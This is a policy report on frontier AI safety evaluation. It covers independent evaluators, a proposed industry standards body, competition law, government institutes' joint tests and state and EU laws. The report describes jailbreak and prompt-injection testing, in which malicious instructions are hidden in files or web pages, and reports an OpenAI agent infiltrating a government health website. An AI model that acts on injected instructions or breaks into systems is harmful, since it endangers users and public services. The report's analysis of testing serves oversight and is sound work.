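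METR is now the closest the two companies have to a shared tester. It could hold both to the same standard with comparable access, which neither company could do to the other in 2025. How well it could compare them is less certain, because the negotiators discussed protecting trade secrets by barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Under such a rule, METR could send a separate team to each company, but no evaluator would have seen both.

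### Who pays and who can publish

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that it had chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but it acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

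Besides being paid for the evaluations, Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so a damaging safety report could hurt its own sales as well as Anthropic's. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wrote that an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears to fail that condition. The researchers also wrote that the companies should not own or govern an evaluator, or make its payment depend on its findings.

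Responding to concerns about accountability, Anthropic said that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that embedded evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable". It gave the urgency of the work as its reason for paying Accenture directly. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

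This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic is handing its responsibility to a contractor, but a weaker answer to concerns about independence. A second evaluator helps only if it can look at the same things. According to Clubic, Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other large clients, so it may well pass that test, which is easier than the one in the researchers' letter.

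METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It is funded by donations and grants, including some from public bodies such as the UK's AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has nevertheless questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

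Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI still select the people who assess them, while a bank cannot pick its examiner or decline to renew a contract after a bad report. Supervision can be independent even when industry funds it, since national banks in the US pay the fees that fund their federal regulator.

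The companies have also fought over publication. In September Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people told Reuters, in a story published by The Indian Express, that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic disputed the overall account but confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose that it has made major redactions.

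A company's right to approve these reports is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on them, because readers may see only the favourable ones and never learn that others exist. Redactions do less damage if the evaluator can object to them publicly, as METR can, because readers then know that something is missing. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators and audits part of frontier AI legislation. A law could prevent companies from choosing their own evaluators and setting the terms of publication.

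### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

An industry body could pool the money sooner. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for stockbrokers in the United States, inspects firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join FINRA.

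Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be planning a standards body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Reports conflict on whether it already exists, but OpenAI's statements describe work in progress. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies to create a standards body. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the discussions had been under way for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

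OpenAI has confirmed plans for an industry body that sets standards. If the body followed FINRA's model, it would also inspect its members and discipline those that fell short. The three companies would presumably be the first members. No law would require other developers to join, so Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer could stay out.

Unlike FINRA, the planned body would start without federal oversight, although the companies first wanted it, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

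The authority's work could overlap somewhat with that of CAISSI, which already has testing agreements with all three companies. If the authority ran its own tests, developers might have to go through both sets, or they might offer the government the authority's results in place of CAISSI's. The two could instead divide the work, with CAISSI testing for national security threats and the authority setting standards for how companies manage risk. But CAISSI is short of money and leadership, so a well-funded industry body could become the main source of American standards by default.

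### The arguments about self-regulation

The usual argument for letting the companies start on their own is speed. Amodei wrote that because laws take time to pass and AI is advancing quickly, developers "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The companies also employ many of the people who know how to run these tests.

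Shared funding would also make evaluators more independent of developers. If every member paid dues and the authority assigned the evaluators, no developer would hire its own, and an evaluator would not lose its income by displeasing one client. Ehsan argues that the first company to accept outside warnings takes on legal risk that its rivals avoid, and that a rule for everyone removes this disadvantage.

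However, the Standards Authority would be voluntary, so a developer that left or lost its membership could go on selling its models, whereas a brokerage expelled by FINRA can no longer do most of its business. The founders would also write their own rules, and could require only what they already do. Microsoft's Satya Nadella has welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against leaving oversight to a few entities. Cohere, a smaller developer, objected to the authority and raised the prospect of a "cartel". Ehsan warns that dominant companies certifying each other could keep out new entrants without making anyone safer.

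Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, places responsibility on each company alone, saying it should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. That is sensible advice, but it gives customers and governments no way to know whether a company's confidence is justified.

Pooled funding is the best feature of the plan, and it does not depend on self-regulation. A government could collect the same fees and assign the same evaluators, as bank regulators do. The argument for an industry body is therefore mainly that it could be set up sooner. Without powers to inspect and punish, the body would add little to what the Frontier Model Forum already does.

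### What competition law permits

All of these schemes involve competitors working together, which competition law restricts. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar ban. American courts treat agreements to fix prices or divide up customers as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most other cooperation by whether it does more harm than good to competition.

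Rivals can usually share test methods, descriptions of jailbreaks and evidence that a kind of model behaves dangerously, because this information reveals little about commercial plans and sharing it can make products better. The risk grows when companies exchange prices, costs, customer terms or launch dates. Results from an unreleased model are harder to share because they can reveal to a competitor what is coming and when. An independent evaluator could hold the full results and pass on only what the other companies need to fix a common weakness.

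Common standards are normally lawful too, provided that competitors do not use them to harm rivals. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines favour standards that are voluntary, available on fair terms and written through a transparent process open to anyone. A self-regulator that made its standards compulsory for members would not meet the first of these conditions and would need closer examination.

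In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after an executive of a leading manufacturer used the society to suggest that a newcomer's boiler safety device was dangerous. The executive also sat on one of the society's committees. A frontier AI body with committees made up of employees of its three founders would run the same risk each time it gave a competitor's model a failing result.

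An agreement to slow down is the hardest case, because a joint promise by several companies to delay their models looks like an agreement to restrict supply. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Good intentions may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Three developers who agree not to release any models for six months are in much greater legal danger than one that decides alone to hold back a model that fails a shared test.

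FINRA has some protection from antitrust law that the planned authority would lack. American courts have exempted certain rules of stock exchanges and of FINRA's predecessor because the SEC had the power to supervise them. Without government oversight, the three AI companies may get their body sooner, but they would have less legal room to make it act like a regulator.

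## Whether one institute's test results can stand in for another's

Government institutes don't compete for customers, so they can compare test results more freely than developers can. Ten of them belong to the Network, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Members ran three joint testing exercises between October 2024 and July 2025, and Singapore and South Korea published a follow-up in June 2026.

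These exercises test whether different institutes' results are comparable. If two institutes give one model the same test and get clearly different scores, the difference must come from how they tested it. The models in the Network's three exercises date from 2025 or earlier, and the institutes wrote that they were mainly interested in method. The scores are therefore evidence about testing methods, not about the safety of current models.

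### The 2024 pilot

In a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) presented the pilot as a proof of concept for its first meeting, in San Francisco. One test was GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems that was already too easy to show differences between good models.

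All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the US institute's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 89.9% in Singapore's.

The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the cap on the length of the model's reasoning and to parsing, the step in which the scoring software extracts the final answer from the model's text. A model can work out the right number and still get no credit if it reaches the cap before answering or the software extracts the wrong text. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% as the share of answers marked wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three-fifths of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test set-up.

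The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, more than their stated margins of 0.6 and 0.5 would account for. The British team used different worked examples, which may be the reason.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the text does not answer every question. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

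| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the test | 82.7 |

Singapore's listed settings differ from the UK's only in the worked examples, so the examples may account for a difference of about four points. The US team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so nobody can tell which change produced most of its 9.4-point lead over the UK.

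All of these scores are valid. The British figure estimates how well the model does with little help, and the American figure estimates how well it does after someone has worked on the prompt. For a dangerous ability, the American figure is usually more relevant, because an attacker can work on the prompt too. An institute that used the British score as a measure of the model's full ability would have underestimated that ability by at least nine points.

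### Languages and AI judges

The US institute also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples were in English even in the other languages' tests, which may have widened the gap.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested languages more thoroughly. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking.

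A third AI model judged the same answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. Asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test, one model explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

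A human reviewer's verdict also depends on where the reviewer is. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers and found that one prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, was about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot's work had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the model had no copyright reason to refuse the prompt there.

In July 2025 the nine members other than the US ran a third exercise, this one on agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the part Singapore led, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

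The larger, closed model passed 33% to 57% of tasks depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The smaller, open model passed 14% to 35%, averaging about 23%. One of the two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, far more than the judge in the multilingual exercise had. Both were usually too lenient but were stricter than the humans in Mandarin, so no single correction would fix their scores.

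The pass rates are also hard to interpret, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by mishandling the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures, which are inconvenient but not dangerous. It is more worrying that an agent could pass a test because it lacks skill. On tasks from well-meaning users, including tasks with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, both models did better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that they were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A government that relied only on another institute's pass rate could mistake a model's poor Farsi for an effective safeguard.

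Even within this one report, the larger model's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter, with no explanation of the difference.

### Settings that changed the cyber scores

AISI led the other half of the agent exercise, working with the EU AI Office and Australia's institute. They ran two open models, labelled E and F, on hacking puzzles from two public sets, the 79-task Intercode and the much harder 40-task Cybench. They set a baseline and then changed one setting at a time.

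The choice of test had the largest effect. With the same settings, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench.

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed, probably because Model F's other settings already ruled out unlikely words. But in their closing recommendations, Seah and colleagues name Model F as the one sensitive to temperature, apparently by mistake. Anyone who followed the recommendation without reading the analysis would adjust the wrong model.

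Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. That finding no longer held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which typically needed far more tokens on Zero Energy. The testers had concluded from it that the limit should be set past the point where more tokens stop helping. That advice still holds, but the limit has to be worked out again for each new model.

Taking away one of the models' main tools lowered their scores only slightly. A model without the Python tool, for example, could still run Python through the command line. But on Intercode, removing the Python tool multiplied Model E's token use by 13 and Model F's by 120, so two testers could report similar success rates but very different token use.

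Each model attempted every task ten times. On about half the Intercode tasks (39 for Model E and 45 for Model F), the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A task solved once in ten attempts adds 0.1 points to an average score but a full point to a score that counts any success. The second score is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Stronger models could have worked around many of these faults, but the scores may still be too low. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy, however, made the test easier.

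### The Singapore and Korea follow-up

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports the closest thing so far to a controlled test of whether two institutes would reach the same result. Singapore and South Korea each wrote six office-style scenarios, such as preparing an email for a new employee from files that also contain passwords. Both then ran all 12 scenarios, ten times each, on the same three models, with the same scoring criteria and the same AI judge. But each built its own testing software, and they connected the models to tools and simulated users in different ways.

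The table gives the number of runs, out of 60, in which the model did everything correctly and leaked nothing. Singapore's published percentages leave out 17 runs on the Korean scenarios that did not finish within its limit; the table counts them as unsuccessful.

| Model | Singapore's scenarios, run by Singapore | Singapore's scenarios, run by Korea | Korea's scenarios, run by Singapore | Korea's scenarios, run by Korea |
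|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 35 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| C | 14 | 16 | 10 | 11 |

On this measure, five of the six pairs differ by two runs or fewer, which is closer agreement than Baek and colleagues suggest when they stress how hard it was to reproduce each other's scores. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where it completed the whole task correctly in 35 of Singapore's runs and only 21 of Korea's, though it was fully safe in all but one of its 120 runs.

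More detailed scores agreed less well. On Korea's scenarios, Model A met 86.4% of the correctness criteria when Singapore ran the tests, the lowest share of the three models, but 90.2% when Korea ran them, the highest share. Model B met the largest share of the safety criteria in all four sets of runs. Another government could reasonably have relied on the finding that Model B was the safest of the three, but relying on the correctness ranking would have been unwise.

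The AI judge probably caused little of the variation. In a sample that people reviewed, it agreed with them on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The institutes had broken each task into 5 to 15 factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email disclosed any API keys (passwords for software), rather than vaguer ones about "sensitive information". Such specific questions are a promising remedy for the unreliable judging of 2025, though the two exercises used different tasks and the follow-up was not designed to compare languages.

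One of the few disagreements concerned an agent that never opened the files containing the secrets. The judge counted it as safe, while the human reviewer said the run had not tested its safety. With Model C on Korea's scenarios, 19.1% of the safety criteria went untested in this way in Korea's runs, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. A safety score should be reported with this percentage, because otherwise an incompetent agent can look careful.

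### What to fix and what to disclose

An institute that wants to reuse another's result needs at least the following:

| Item | What the original tester should state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release, any compression, who hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on |
| Tools and environment | What software and access the model had, and any faults that turned up in the transcripts |
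| Token limit | The cap, how many runs reached it, and whether the score was still rising there |
| Prompting effort | The prompts, worked examples and temperature, and how much work went into tuning them |
| Scoring | How the software extracts answers, what counts as a pass, how unfinished and untested cases count, and how often AI and human judges disagree in each language |
| Uncertainty | The number of tasks and runs, the margin of error, and whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts |

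How closely two institutes' test settings must match depends on what one wants to conclude from the other's results. Suppose Japan's institute wants to know whether a model can solve at least one professional-level hacking task. One well-documented success in a British test would show that it can, whatever settings Japan would have chosen, provided the transcripts rule out cheating and shortcuts. A failure in the British test would be much harder to rely on, because a poor prompt or a low token limit could have caused it.

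If Japan wants to show that its own model is safer than one Britain tested, the two institutes would need to use the same tasks, tools, token limit and scoring. They should put the same effort into prompting each model but need not use the same prompt or temperature, since a setting that suits one model may limit another's performance.

Testers sometimes try to avoid these problems by comparing a new model with older ones on the same test, so that the quirks of the set-up affect them all. But a model's lead over its predecessors may hold only on that test. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the American institute's 40 cyber challenges, while the best older model solved 35%. On the British institute's beginner-level challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best older model 46%. The American gap is only four challenges, and the version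 of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble using tools, which each institute tried to fix by adapting its own agent software.

Disclosing test settings is not always enough either. In the 2024 pilot, Singapore could have published every setting it knew about without revealing the parsing problem, because its team had not yet noticed it. The institutes found the problem by exchanging code and logs, so anyone who plans to base an important decision on another institute's score should ask for both. Even then, the law may require a regulator to run or commission its own test.

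### What the Network has agreed

Members confirmed a new mandate along with the Network's new name in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The UK became coordinator for 2026, and in February AISI published eight principles on which the members agreed. Besides clear objectives, error checks and repeatable methods, they want testers to:

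- decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and choose prompts and settings to suit
- include estimates of uncertainty
- report each evaluation separately
- put the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow
- consider other languages and cultures

These principles address most of the problems in the joint exercises, but they are too general to make scores match. The British and American teams could have followed all of them in 2024 and still reported different scores, 73.3 and 82.7, on the same reading test.

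The Network completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), in July 2026 around a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the document covers how to choose a benchmark, make model settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's full ability, keep logs, and find bugs. NAAIMES (2026) addresses outside evaluators in particular and builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide.

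The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) applies only to automated evaluations, which it defines as tests that use repeatable methods and score each item without direct human judgement, often with a language model as the scorer. It therefore does not cover uplift studies. If many institutes adopt the same guidance, they will also miss the same problems, and an obvious place to check for these is the use of AI judges in less widely used languages.

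In February, the members had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, what to test first when money is short, or how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it. Several have since published their own answers. France's institute advises testers to start from the decision the result will inform and to run cheap tests before expensive ones. Singapore's institute has written about building realistic tests for whole systems.

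Canada's institute took up the hardest open question, how much to publish. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust their results. The Canadian institute would still withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. This is sensible for public reports, but a second institute may need those details to find a fault. For the most dangerous tests, institutes would need a private way to exchange these details as well as a public template.

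The Network plans to work next on agents, where the joint exercises exposed the most problems.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

An institute can properly check another institute's result only if it can run the test itself. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published reports of the Network's three exercises and recorded what each member did, 29 roles in all. The figures in the table are numbers of exercises.

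| Institute | Led all or part | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero means that the reports mention no such role. The institute may still have had one, since the 2024 report, for example, names only its three leaders.

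The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. The other institutes mostly supplied translations, native-speaker reviews of the answers, and analysis. Canada did all three for Farsi in the agent exercise and helped analyse the cyber results, but there is no record that it ran a model in any exercise. Kenya's institute reviewed Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise. For the agent exercise, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring rules.

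Adan and colleagues point out that income alone cannot explain this division, since Canada is rich and Kenya is not. The documents also don't show whether either country wanted to run models. Dividing the work can be efficient, because Singapore doesn't need to hire a Kiswahili specialist if Kenya has one, and Kenya doesn't need to pay for computing that Singapore already has.

Institutes that do not run models are at a disadvantage. In the agent exercise, the AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers could readily notice the errors in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the scoring that produced them. Telugu and Hindi were even less protected from such errors, because India does not belong to the Network. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

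South Korea has gone furthest toward running the tests itself. Its institute reviewed and translated material in early 2025, ran its own variations on the agent tests that July, and by 2026 had the software to run all 12 scenarios. Only those runs showed that the model Singapore found least accurate on the Korean scenarios could also come first.

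## How laws use standards and tests made elsewhere

Legislators have to decide in advance which outside work a developer may use to meet a legal duty, whereas an institute can decide case by case how far to trust another institute's score. Frontier AI laws so far mostly let developers reuse published documents and incident reports. Few provisions let an earlier test replace a new one. The clearest is in the EU's code of practice, and it mainly helps companies reuse their own work.

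### California's SB 53 and outside standards

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework. The first is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

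SB 53 does not name a standard or require developers to adopt one. A company could choose NIST's testing guides, the Network's best-practice document or a competitor's method. Its choice then has legal force, because a company that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary guide can therefore bind one developer while remaining optional for another. The penalty also gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little, and Stelling and colleagues had already found many commitments too vague to check.

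Developers can also reuse their system cards to comply with California's SB 53. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It can include these in a system card, so a company could describe a test by METR or the UK's AISI there and use the same description to comply with the law. SB 53 doesn't require an outside test, so a company that used no third-party evaluators can report that.

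*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as trusting companies to manage risk while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is the weaker part of this design. An earlier draft would have strengthened it by requiring annual third-party audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them.

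### What New York and Illinois copied

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, before California acted, then agreed to rewrite it to follow California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the same ten framework topics as SB 53 in the same order. It also defines catastrophic risk the same way, covering certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

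Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as substantially modelled on the other two laws. The table compares all three. For Illinois, it uses the engrossed text of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the version that one chamber sends to the other.

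| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | How it "handles" the same ten, "in detail" | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe one occurred | Same as New York |
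| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

A developer can write one framework for all three states by following the strictest wording on each topic. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have in effect created a national compliance standard. That is a fair description of the paperwork but much less true of the safety tests, because none of the states sets a capability threshold or a test of its own. Anthropic and Google DeepMind can therefore keep their different biological thresholds and comply in all three states.

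Illinois also requires large developers to provide their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format. Researchers could then compare releases without copying figures out of system cards by hand, although the developers may still have run different tests.

The audit is the largest addition. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules and how well its internal controls work. The law does not require the auditor to test the model. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other.

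That last condition may be easier to meet than the one in the researchers' letter on independent evaluators. For example, the engrossed text does not settle whether Accenture's other business with Anthropic would count as a financial interest. Officials in other states will be able to read the published audits for free. The audits will show whether a company kept its promises, but officials will have to judge for themselves whether the promises were adequate.

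### Counting compliance with one law toward another

All three states have planned for a federal rule that might overlap with their own. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal version is then "deemed in compliance" with the state's reporting section, but it violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. A federal guidance document with no penalties of its own could therefore become enforceable against any company that declared it would follow it.

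New York copied this arrangement but also requires a developer that follows the federal rule to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. This improves on California's version, under which the state might never learn of an incident unless the federal government passed the report on.

Compliance with a designated federal rule can satisfy the whole Illinois Act, but under the engrossed text that rule must also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. A federal law that covers only incident reporting could therefore replace part of the California and New York laws but no part of the Illinois Act.

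SB 53 can also bring in outside rules when its definitions are updated. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update those definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. The department has to consider thresholds in international standards and align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The legislature would still have to make any change.

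None of these clauses covers foreign law, but a different bill does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced that February as SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify instead by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or by signing a testing agreement with a US federal agency. Compliance with another state's similar framework would also count. A developer would not need new documents for a model if it expected no material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

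The federal option in SB 3444 has a serious flaw because it depends on whether a developer has a testing agreement, not on how its models perform. A developer would still qualify if its model did badly in the government's tests. The agreement would have to let the government release information about its evaluations of public models, but the government would not have to release it. By the summer, the Trump administration had stopped its own institute from publishing such assessments.

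### External evaluators and similar models in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, and one way to show that they have done so is to follow a voluntary code of practice. The code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

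The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, encourages several kinds of reuse. Signatories "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" to a model's risks. They may save effort by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and they may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics. They can also use a new technique if they can show that the results are at least as safe.

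Signatories must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. These evaluators need relevant expertise and must protect confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. These conditions do not depend on the evaluator's nationality. For example, if METR has examined a model at Anthropic's offices, its work might meet the European requirement, provided it covered the right risks and the contract let the AI Office see the findings.

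A company can avoid the external evaluation if it shows either that the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the code's process, or that the company could not find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The exception for similar models is the closest current rules come to letting a developer use one model's test for another. A developer that releases a small update could compare it with the previous version and, if the two are similar enough, avoid a new external evaluation. Benchmark performance is part of that comparison, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The developer also needs to know the earlier model well, so the exception is mostly useful for a company's own models. OpenAI, for example, could hardly rely on a test of Claude without learning far more about Claude than Anthropic would want to disclose.

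Similar benchmark scores can also be misleading. Two models that both answer nearly every question correctly on an easy quiz may differ greatly on a long cyber task. A developer that uses this exception should therefore choose benchmarks that are still hard for both models.

The exception for missing evaluators could matter more than its drafters intended. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, notes that qualified evaluators are still scarce. If developers release models faster than the supply of evaluators can grow, more developers will qualify for the exception. The AI Office can still run its own evaluation in these cases, so a company's own tests may not be final.

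### Australia's plan and the network of institutes

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six of them. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
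- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or a definition of the companies the law would cover. On the same day, it released a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website, which helps explain the emphasis on rapid reporting.

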